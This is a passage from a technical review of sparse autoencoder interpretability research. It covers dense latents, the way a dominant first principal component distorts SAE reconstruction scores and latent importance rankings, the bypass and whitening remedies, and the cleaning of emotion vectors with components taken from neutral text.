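Suppose an activation has a part of length 3 that the output layer reads and a perpendicular part of length 4 in the near-nullspace, so its total length is 5. Suppose also that only two words are plausible and their scores differ by 3 after normalisation, which gives them probabilities of 95% and 5% and an entropy of 0.19. If a researcher removes the near-nullspace part, the total length falls to 3, and normalisation makes the remaining part 5/3 as large as before. The scores then differ by 5, the probabilities become 99.3% and 0.7%, and the entropy falls to 0.04. The model becomes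 more confident even though the removed part had no direct effect on either word. If the researcher freezes the normalisation so that it still divides by 5, removing the part doesn't change the probabilities.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues ran both versions of this experiment on about 10,000 tokens, replacing the activation's component along a latent's decoder direction with a constant. For one near-nullspace latent, this lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, and the change was far larger than for 50 randomly chosen latents. The effect was much smaller when they froze the normalisation. The combined activation of this latent and its antipodal partner also correlated strongly with the entropy.

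Among the six classes, this is the best evidence that the model uses a dense latent, because the experiment also identifies the mechanism. The evidence does not cover the whole class, since removing some other near-nullspace latents had a negligible effect. The researchers speculate that those latents may carry the attention-sink signal, which would have no further use at layer 25 because no attention module comes after that layer.

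### What the retraining test proves

The retraining test shows that dense latents depend on a particular subspace of the activations, and rules out the idea that SAE training creates them regardless of the data. The test does not show that every direction in that subspace is meaningful.

Suppose someone adds random noise to every activation along one direction, drawn separately for each token. If the noise varies enough, an SAE can reduce its error by using an antipodal pair of latents to reconstruct it. Projecting out the direction and retraining the SAE would make the pair disappear, so these latents would pass the test even though they represent only noise.

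A sum of unrelated sparse features in Gemma's activations could look much like deliberately added random numbers, even though the activations contain none. If 100 independent features are each present on 1% of tokens and all have a small component along u, 63% of tokens contain at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A latent along u could then be dense without representing any one thing. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of this kind, and say that telling them from truly dense features remains an open problem.

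The control matched the two sets of latents by number but not by variance, and the dense set probably accounts for much more variance. A control that also matched variance would show whether dense latents disappear because of something specific to their subspace or because the SAE has less variance left to reconstruct.

Even if the subspace is meaningful, its individual latents may not be. When two signals are both present on nearly every token, an SAE can reconstruct them from many pairs of axes in the same plane, and the sparsity penalty does little to favour the right pair. This could explain why different initialisations produce different latents in the same subspace. Sentence and paragraph latents may mix signals in this way, since the researchers found them hard to tell apart.

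Sparse latents are not a reliable standard of comparison either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data.

The title *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* overstates the evidence, because the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents and nearly all of the interpretation comes from one model, with a single SAE per layer.

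### Where the dense signal goes under a penalty

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues present their results as a challenge to penalties on dense latents, but Google DeepMind has continued to use such penalties. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe a public collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models. They used an aggressive frequency penalty and report that it can eliminate all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that latents that were active more often were slightly less interpretable.

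The penalty changes the SAE but not the model's activations. If those activations contain dense signals, the SAE must either leave them out, which increases its error, or rebuild them from rarer latents. The error rose only slightly in the earlier experiments on Gemma 2 9B, which suggests that those SAEs mostly rebuilt the signals. For example, eight latents, each active on 5% of tokens and covering a different range of positions, could replace one position latent active on 40%. Each of the eight might be easier to describe, but a researcher would no longer find a single direction that tracks position in the dictionary.

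## The first principal component in sparse autoencoder training and scoring

In Gemma 2 2B, one pair of dense latents reconstructs most of PC1 and has no clear interpretation. Delisle and Tan examined how a dominant PC1 affects SAEs in ten language models, from a 70-million-parameter Pythia to Llama-3.1-70B. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per token on five million middle-layer activations, using two to five random seeds. They found that PC1 distorts common measurements of how well an SAE reconstructs the activations and of which latents matter most to the model.

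### Variance explained when one direction dominates

The usual reconstruction score is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − μ‖²,

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always returns the mean scores 1. Variance explained is 1 − FVU.

The error x − x̂ has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up. Let V be the total variance and w₁ PC1's share of it. The variance along PC1 is w₁V, so an SAE that leaves a fraction FVU_PC1 of it unexplained has an error of w₁V · FVU_PC1 in that direction. The error in all other directions is likewise (1 − w₁)V · FVU_content. Adding the two and dividing by V gives

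FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content.

"Content" here is only a label for the variance outside PC1, whether or not it represents anything.

Because training minimises squared error, the SAE learns to reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In these SAEs, the error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total error. Without the first term, the equation becomes

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1/(1 − w₁).

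Delisle and Tan call the right-hand side the dominance factor. It matched the measured ratio to within 0.2% in all nine models they checked.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and nothing else would explain 99.89% of the total variance. Everything the real SAEs learned about the other 3,583 directions added only 0.07 percentage points to the score.

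| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Of the SAEs compared, the Qwen SAEs explain the largest share of total variance but the smallest share of the variance outside PC1. They still capture real structure there. For comparison, picking the 64 most useful principal components separately for each token would leave 47% of that variance unexplained.

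The problem also affects some published SAEs. The median ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 for three other collections. One of these is OpenAI's GPT-2 set, whose developers rescale every activation to the same length before encoding it. An OpenAI SAE from this set had a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

Alibaba's Qwen Scope had a median ratio of 99, but that figure is a little unfair because Delisle and Tan included extremely long activations, which Qwen Scope's developers had removed from the training data. When Delisle and Tan dropped the longest 0.8% of activations, the ratio fell to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers.

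### Important latents that differ between runs

To measure a latent's importance, Delisle and Tan set it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, passed the result to the model and recorded how much the model's loss rose. They then looked for each SAE's 50 most important latents in SAEs trained from other seeds. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any latent in the other SAE.

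The 50 most important latents were less reproducible than the whole dictionary in seven of the ten models, and PC1's share was at least 93% in all seven. We might expect the opposite, since the model and data should determine the most important latents most strongly. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the top 50 had a counterpart in another run, compared with 46.6% of all latents. In Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, 4% to 13% of the top 50 had one. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is weakest, 87% and 92% did.

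The unshared latents have decoder directions that are moderately aligned with PC1, where alignment is the squared cosine between the two directions. Latents with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the normal rate for their SAE, those with intermediate alignment recurred at most 2.6% of the time, and the few with an alignment of at least 0.6 recurred in every run. Delisle and Tan call the intermediate latents tiles because they jointly cover PC1. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active dictionary.

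The problem affects only the top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's 300 most important latents, 60% were shared, a higher rate than in the whole dictionary. But researchers often use this kind of ranking to pick a few latents to study.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing latent. Using the latent's average value instead of zero made little difference, and 4% of GPT-2's top 50 were shared. Delisle and Tan also replaced each active value with another positive value of the same latent, leaving zeros unchanged. The shared portion then rose to 83% for GPT-2 but was only 27.5% for Pythia-1.4B.

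### Many ways to reconstruct one direction

Suppose an activation is (12, 0, 0) and PC1 is the first axis. One latent with direction (1, 0, 0) and value 12 reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with value 10:

10 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 · (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (12, 0, 0).

The parts outside PC1 cancel. An SAE trained from another seed could use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Its latents would have a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with those of the first SAE, so none would count as shared, although both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly. Any other tilt would also work, because TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are. Infinitely many solutions therefore have zero training loss.

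A penalty on the sum of the latents' values would break the tie, because the single aligned latent has a total of 12 and the tilted pair has a total of 20. If each latent in the pair makes an angle θ with PC1, their total is 12/cos θ. Delisle and Tan prove that the total is at least the activation's length, and equals it only when every active latent points in the same direction as the activation.

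They tested this by adding such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. At the highest penalty strength, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. SAEs with the older ReLU design, which already includes this kind of penalty, shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 in every model tested.

The penalty did not replace the tiles with a single aligned latent, although the simple example suggests it should. The number of moderately aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred between runs, up from 3%. The lack of a single aligned latent is compatible with the proof because real activations also extend in directions other than PC1, so the latent with the lowest penalty points along the whole activation rather than along PC1.

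The right penalty strength also depends on the training setup. In another GPT-2 experiment with slightly different settings, the same penalty left only 53 of 3,072 latents in use.

Starting one latent along PC1 is a more direct fix. In GPT-2, this reduced the median number of tiles from 65 to one and raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 68%. However, the variance left unexplained outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%. About a quarter of the previously active latents also became inactive, which may explain the extra error.

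### Why removing one latent does so much damage

If we remove the first latent of the tilted pair, the reconstruction changes from (12, 0, 0) to (6, −8, 0). It loses half of its PC1 component and gains a value of −8 on the second axis, where the original activation was zero. The squared error is 100, of which 36 lies along PC1 and 64 along the second axis.

The error from removing one latent grows as the two tilt further from PC1. If each has a cosine of only 0.1 with PC1, both need a value of 60, and removing one causes a squared error of 3,600. Removing both causes a squared error of only 144, the squared length of the activation, even though it removes everything the pair represents.

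To see which part of the error harms the model, Delisle and Tan split what each top-50 latent adds to the reconstruction into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. Removing only the part outside PC1 left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models. The range across all nine models tested was 71% to 107%. The figure can exceed 100% because effects on the loss do not add up exactly. In GPT-2, removing only the part along PC1 caused about 1% of the damage.

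This experiment alone does not prove that cancellation is responsible. An ordinary, meaningful latent also lies almost entirely outside PC1, so removing that part alone would do nearly as much damage as removing the whole latent. The two Gemma models scored 106% and 107%, even though most of their top latents are reproducible.

A direct measurement of cancellation is more convincing. For latents aligned with PC1, the researchers summed the squared lengths of the parts outside PC1 and divided by the squared length of the parts' vector sum. This ratio is about 1 when the parts are unrelated and much larger when they cancel. It was 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for random sets of latents.

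Large damage from ablating a latent is therefore weak evidence that the latent represents something. It may only show that the latent was balancing other latents, which another training run would balance differently.

### What PC1 itself contributes

The individual tiles are arbitrary, but the model depends on PC1. While running the model, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 component with its average over all tokens, and then, in a second test, with its average over tokens at the same position in the text. The table shows the model's loss.

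| Model | Unchanged | Average over all tokens | Average at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

The earlier mean-ablation experiments on massive activations kept the large values in their original locations. Here, averaging over all tokens removes the difference between locations, and every model in the table performs worse. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using a separate average for each position restores performance, so these models seem to use little of PC1 beyond a signal that marks the first token. Position averages are not enough to restore performance in Qwen-2.5-7B, so its large values must also depend on the text.

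The first principal component (PC1) contains little information about a text's sentiment, news topic or emotion. Classifiers trained on full activations to identify these averaged 79% to 86% accuracy, depending on the model, and removing PC1 changed this by less than 0.2 percentage points. Classifiers trained on PC1 alone averaged 38% to 40%, close to chance. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 is nearly equivalent to the activation's norm, with a correlation above 0.999.

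### Bypass and post-hoc exclusion

Bypass keeps PC1 away from the SAE without taking it away from the model. With v₁ as the unit vector along PC1, the procedure is:

1. Compute μ and v₁ from the training activations.
2. Train the SAE on x − μ − v₁v₁ᵀ(x − μ), the centred activation without its PC1 component.
3. Add μ and the original component v₁v₁ᵀ(x − μ) to the SAE's output before passing it to the model.

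Post-hoc exclusion is simpler and needs no retraining. The researcher takes an existing SAE and excludes every latent with a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01 from the importance ranking. This excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of the latents in use. The cutoff is strict (an alignment of 0.01 is a cosine of only 0.1), so it may also exclude some meaningful latents.

The first four numerical columns show the percentage of latents shared between runs. The last shows how much bypass reduced the error outside PC1.

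| Model | All latents | Top 50, standard | Top 50, post-hoc | Top 50, bypass | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 2.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 1.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 1.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 4.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 33.9% |
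| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 0.8% |

Post-hoc exclusion and retraining both make the top latents far more reproducible, and they work about equally well. The case for retraining therefore depends mainly on reconstruction, which improved substantially only in Qwen-2.5-7B. Replacing that model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised its loss by 0.115 with a standard SAE and by 0.065 with bypass, a 44% smaller increase. In the other eight models tested, the increase was 0.6% to 10.6% smaller with bypass.

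Part of the gain comes from bypass using a separate number for PC1 in addition to 64 latents, while a standard SAE uses only the 64 latents. With 63 latents plus that number, bypass kept 99% of its improvement in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68% to 80% in three other models. The rest of the gain probably comes from freeing latents to represent other directions. On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions aligned with PC1.

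Neither method fixes instability in general. With bypass, only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred between runs, about the same as before.

Delisle and Tan found a similar pattern in crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but reconstruct two sets of activations with one shared dictionary. Bypassing PC1 in both sets raised top-50 sharing from 3–4% to 83–93%.

### Are the new top latents more useful?

The evidence is mixed on whether the more reproducible latents are also more useful. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each of the top 100 latents and another use the descriptions to predict where the latents would be active. They ran the test twice, swapping the models' roles the second time. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

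Bypass improved the scores in both tests for GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models. Pythia-1.4B's average rose from 0.55 to 0.73 in one test and from 0.67 to 0.74 in the other. But Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from about 0.83 to 0.74 in both, and Gemma-2-2B's fell by about 0.04. Llama's scores may have dropped because its tiles are active almost only on the first token, which makes them easy to describe. If so, an arbitrary latent can get an excellent interpretability score.

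Bypass made almost no difference to sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few selected latents. With 20 latents, average accuracy over four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

The researchers tested steering on subject–verb agreement. They selected five of the top 50 latents and copied their values from a sentence with a singular subject into a matching sentence with a plural one, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if it made the model switch between "is" and "are", and if the model did not switch when the values came from a sentence where only another noun had changed.

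| Model | Standard | Post-hoc exclusion | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Doubling the edit raised the success rate with post-hoc exclusion to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen-2.5-7B, while the rate with the standard latents stayed below 1%. In these models, the latents chosen by the original rankings were evidently useless for this task. On a second task, identifying who received something, success rates were below 4% in nearly every model with either remedy.

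### Excluding tokens or removing more components

If massive activations occurred only on the first token, researchers could skip that token instead of removing a direction. Delisle and Tan tested this by recomputing PC1 without the first token.

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, first position excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
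| Llama-3.1-8B, with start marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |

Skipping the first token is enough in GPT-2 but hardly helps in the Pythia models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it works only if the text begins with the model's special start marker. Without the marker, large values evidently appear on later tokens as well.

In GPT-2, leaving first tokens out of the importance calculation raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70% without retraining the SAEs.

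Leaving all very long activations out of SAE training causes a different problem. In GPT-2, an SAE trained this way reconstructed ordinary tokens as well as bypass did, but reconstructed the excluded tokens very poorly. When its reconstructions replaced all the activations, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE trained this way was worse than bypass even on ordinary tokens.

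The researchers also checked whether removing more than one component would help, using Pythia-160M SAEs trained on one million activations instead of five million.

| Components removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-50 sharing | 4% | 86% | 90% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 84% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first component. Later components make only small differences. One latent accounts for two percentage points, and the test used only two seeds. The results support using k = 1 to reduce tiling in this model, but they do not show whether the other components are nuisance or content.

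Bypassing PC1 is also unnecessary where it is weak. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 explains only 11% of the variance, standard SAEs already shared 96% of their top 50.

### Whitening

Whitening rescales every principal component to the same variance, which reduces PC1's influence without removing the component. In the two-number example, (10a, b) becomes (a, b), so an SAE's reconstruction loss no longer gives a more weight than b.

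Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. If the covariance matrix is Σ = EDEᵀ, with the eigenvectors in E and the variances in D, each activation becomes

z = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ(x − μ).

The SAE encodes and reconstructs z, and the researchers reverse the transformation before computing the reconstruction error. PC1 therefore still has a large weight in that error, but it no longer dominates the SAE's input. The sparsity penalty applies in the whitened space.

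The table shows averages over all their settings for ReLU and TopK SAEs.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Accuracy of a classifier using one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Removing one class without affecting others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

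The classifier gained about five points with both designs. The last two measures improved significantly only for ReLU SAEs, and the reported 372% gain in the last row is relative to a score close to zero. Sarawatula and Klindt acknowledge that whitening gives noisy directions the same weight as all others, so the SAE may use some of its capacity to represent noise. Their figures for variance explained include PC1, so we can't tell from them how the error outside PC1 changed.

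Delisle and Tan compared both methods with a standard SAE in Qwen-2.5-7B, using the same total budget of 64 numbers per token. Whitening lowered the error outside PC1 by 39.4%, and bypass lowered it by 37.6%. Whitening also raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard value, because the SAE reconstructed PC1 less precisely. Even so, the model's loss was lower with either method (2.465) than with the standard SAE (2.505).

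However, their version barely whitens Qwen-2.5-7B's activations. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, they first added a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance to every direction's variance. The other directions average only about a three-millionth of PC1's variance, so this constant makes up most of the divisor for most of them. This mainly shrinks PC1 about a hundredfold relative to the rest, which is close to a partial bypass and would explain the similar results.

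Outside PC1, whitening did not clearly improve reconstruction. It lowered the error by less than 2% in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B and slightly raised it in Gemma-2-2B. Whitening did improve probing, while bypass had almost no effect on it, so the benefit may come from rescaling the directions other than PC1. However, the two teams used different tasks and SAE sizes.

### Dense latents in Gemma and unstable latents elsewhere

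Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that dense latents reflect real structure in the activations. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because they worked mainly on Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 is weaker and the most important latents do recur between runs. In their own SAE for that model, Delisle and Tan found two latents strongly aligned with PC1, which is consistent with the antipodal pair that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues describe.

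PC1 was probably even weaker in the data behind the dense-latent work, which used Gemma Scope, Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2. When Delisle and Tan evaluated these SAEs without start, end and padding tokens, the ratio of content to total error in Gemma 2 2B was 1.25 at layer 12 and 1.04 to 1.06 at layers 6 and 22. By the dominance factor, PC1 holds about 20% of the variance at layer 12 and about 5% at the other two. PC1 in the dense-latent work may therefore not be the direction that massive activations create.

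Tiles and dense latents only partly overlap. Based on the published counts, the average PC1-aligned latent is active on about 5% of tokens in GPT-2, below the usual 10% threshold for a dense latent, but on about a quarter of tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B's tiles are active almost only on first tokens, so they are not dense.

Both papers support the view that a direction can be real even if the latents that reconstruct it are arbitrary. Removing the dense subspace prevents new dense latents from forming, and removing PC1 prevents tiling, so both kinds of latent depend on something in the activations. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the signals inside it. In GPT-2 they tested only for antipodal pairs, so it is unclear whether their six classes of dense latent would reappear in a model where PC1 holds 97% of the variance.

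## Emotion vectors cleaned with components from neutral text

Bypass removes a direction from an SAE's training data. Researchers also remove directions from finished concept vectors, and they often choose which ones to remove by using text where the concept should be absent. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this with vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other groups have since copied the step.

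### The procedure

1. Ask Claude to write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. For 171 emotions, this makes 205,200 stories.
2. Average the residual stream over each story's tokens, starting from the 50th, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. Average the results over all stories for one emotion and subtract the mean across emotions. This gives a raw difference-of-means vector.
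4. Compute the principal components of the model's activations on emotionally neutral transcripts.
5. Take the top components that together explain 50% of the variance and project them out of every emotion vector.

Sofroniew and colleagues took the last two steps because confounds unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the model's activation along the raw vectors. They add in a footnote that the projection reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation in their measurements, but that their qualitative findings also hold with the raw vectors.

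Those findings include evidence that the cleaned vectors can influence the model. The researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities and computed an Elo score for each activity, a rating of how strongly Claude preferred it. Steering with the "blissful" vector on the tokens that described an activity raised its score by 212 on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. We can't infer anything from these results about the part that the cleaning removed.

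### What the cleaning assumes

The cleaning treats whatever varies most in neutral text as irrelevant to emotion. This is plausible for topic or formatting, but texts that are neutral on average can still differ in ways that matter for emotion. A conversation about an urgent software fault and one about pruning roses may both count as neutral, although the second is much calmer.

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and their arousal (how agitated or calm). Suppose a model encodes arousal along the first axis and valence along the second, with anger at (0.8, −0.6) and sadness at (−0.8, −0.6). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.28. If the neutral transcripts differ mainly in calmness, their top component is the arousal axis, and projecting it out turns both vectors into (0, −0.6), so the researcher can no longer tell anger from sadness.

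Formality could cause a milder version of the same problem. Stories about playfulness are probably less formal than stories about guilt, so removing a formality direction might remove part of the difference between the playfulness and guilt vectors.

The cleaning can also fail to remove confounds. If angry stories contain more dialogue than sad ones, the anger vector will partly track dialogue. Neutral transcripts that are all dialogue hardly vary in how much dialogue they contain, so their top components may not include a dialogue direction.

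### Valence and arousal as leading components

Researchers can also run PCA on the emotion vectors themselves, treating each of the 171 vectors as one data point, to find the main ways the emotions differ from one another. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, PC1 explained about 27% of the variance and correlated with human ratings of valence (r = 0.81). PC2 explained about 14% and correlated with ratings of arousal (r = 0.66). The leading component is clearly meaningful content here, so applying all-but-the-top to these vectors would remove much of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

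Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without assistant training. Claude wrote a new set of 205,200 stories and 500 neutral dialogues. At layer 31 of 46, PC1 explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated with valence at 0.72, while PC2 explained 13.4% and correlated with arousal at 0.67. Both correlations use ratings of 45 emotions, and none of 5,000 random shuffles of the ratings matched either one.

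*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), a follow-up, covered six Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. In these models, PC1's correlation with valence stayed between 0.71 and 0.78, while PC2's correlation with arousal ranged from 0.36 to 0.67.

PC1's share of the variance is a poor guide to how well it tracks valence. In layers 12 to 21 of Gemma 2 27B, PC1 explained 35% of the variance on average, but its correlation with valence was only 0.48. In layers 27 to 34, it explained 27%, and the correlation was 0.74. PC1 in the earlier layers must also reflect other differences between the emotions or their stories.

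Arousal is less stable. Before layer 27, its correlation with PC2 changes sign between layers, and in many of those layers arousal matches PC1 or PC3 better. The match also depends on the choice of emotions, because the components reflect the researcher's list of words as well as the model. When Hollowell refitted the PCA on random sets of 27 emotions, PC2 was no longer the best match for arousal in two thirds of them, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated.

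*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) removes the leading component of the emotion vectors instead of components from neutral text. In a speech model, one direction accounted for 61–64% of the total squared length of four emotion vectors. Removing it changed the cosine similarity between the angry and happy vectors from 0.69 to −0.56 at layer 24. The sad vector barely changed because it was only weakly aligned with the shared direction. This pattern would fit a direction that represents arousal, since anger and happiness are both more agitated than sadness. However, removing the direction did not fully solve the problem of steering the model towards the requested emotion.

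### Raw and cleaned vectors in Gemma

In Gemma 2 27B, the cleaning removed 18% of the raw vectors' variance. Even 100 random directions in the model's 4,608-dimensional space would account for only about 2%, so emotion vectors overlap with the main variation in neutral text far more than random vectors would. But the cleaning changes their direction only slightly. If each vector lost 18% of its squared length, its cosine similarity with its raw version would be √0.82, or about 0.91.

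The table gives Hollowell's correlations for both versions. The embedding rows use token vectors from before the first layer, cleaned with components from the neutral dialogues' embeddings.

| Correlation | Raw | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 and valence, layer 31 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| PC2 and arousal, layer 31 | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| PC1 and valence, embeddings | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| PC2 and arousal, embeddings | 0.282 | 0.179 |
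| Vector length and position on PC1, layer 31 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

At layer 31, cleaning raised the correlations with human ratings by 0.04 to 0.05. These gains are small for a sample of only 45 rated emotions, where the 95% interval for the cleaned valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85. A paired test could detect a smaller difference, because both versions use the same emotions. The results support the claim by Sofroniew and colleagues that the main findings hold without the cleaning.

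We would expect the drop in arousal at the embeddings if the leading components of the neutral dialogues contained some arousal. But chance could also produce a drop of this size, and the correlation rose at layer 31, so the drop is at most a hint that the cleaning removes content.

The cleaned vectors still had many confounds. Hollowell measured their activations on 47,274 documents and found the token with the highest activation for each emotion. For 90 of the 171 emotions (53%), that token was a numeral, punctuation mark or other symbol, whitespace, or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often (66%), so part of the problem is not specific to emotion vectors. A patent for a combustion engine was among the passages with the highest activations for both "desperate" and "surprised".

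The vectors also had large constant offsets. Hollowell tested them on 12 short scenarios, each meant to evoke one emotion, and the intended emotion never had the highest score. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average score across the scenarios, the intended emotion was in the top 15 every time. Hollowell chose this correction after the first test failed, and treats the result only as a clue. It points to a limitation of the method, which is that PCA subtracts the mean of the neutral activations before finding components, so projecting out the components can leave that mean untouched. A vector that points along the mean will then score highly on almost any text.

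### Emotion detection and steering in Qwen

Cleaning made a much larger difference in two small Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built vectors for eight emotions from GoEmotions, a set of human-labelled Reddit comments. Each vector is the mean activation for one emotion minus the average of the means for the other seven. They computed the neutral components from 12,810 comments labelled neutral.

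At the chosen layers, a single component explained 99.74% of the neutral variance in the smaller model and 99.12% in the larger one. The 50% rule therefore removed one direction, and any threshold up to 99% would have done the same.

This direction probably comes from massive activations, which Delisle and Tan identified as the source of the equally dominant PC1 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Khan and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of each comment, including the first, where massive activations usually occur. Sofroniew and colleagues left it out by starting at the 50th token. Suppose the first token has a value of 10,000 along this direction and the others have 0. The average is then 1,000 for a ten-token comment and 500 for a 20-token comment. Because the average depends on length, the raw gratitude vector will point largely along this direction if grateful comments tend to be shorter than sad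 ones. Khan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They compared raw and cleaned vectors on several measures:

- Emotion detection uses the AUROC, the probability that a random comment with the emotion scores higher than a random comment without it. Chance is 0.5. The figures average all eight emotions and all layers.
- Valence alignment is the cosine similarity between two vectors. One is the average of the four positive emotion vectors minus the average of the four negative ones. The other, the sentiment direction, is the average activation for positive texts minus the average for negative texts.
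- Coverage is the share of the sentiment direction's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the emotion vectors.
- Probe accuracy is that of a classifier trained to predict sentiment from a text's eight emotion scores.
- The steering response is the change in the log-probability of "positive" relative to "negative" when the researchers add the valence vector, averaged with the opposite change when they subtract it. The added vector is 5% as long as the activation.

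| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, cleaned | 3B, raw | 3B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion detection | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Valence alignment, film reviews | 0.041 | 0.599 | 0.232 | 0.551 |
| Valence alignment, tweets | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Coverage, film reviews | 49.5% | 50.2% | 40.9% | 40.5% |
| Coverage, tweets | 59.4% | 66.9% | 57.4% | 62.9% |
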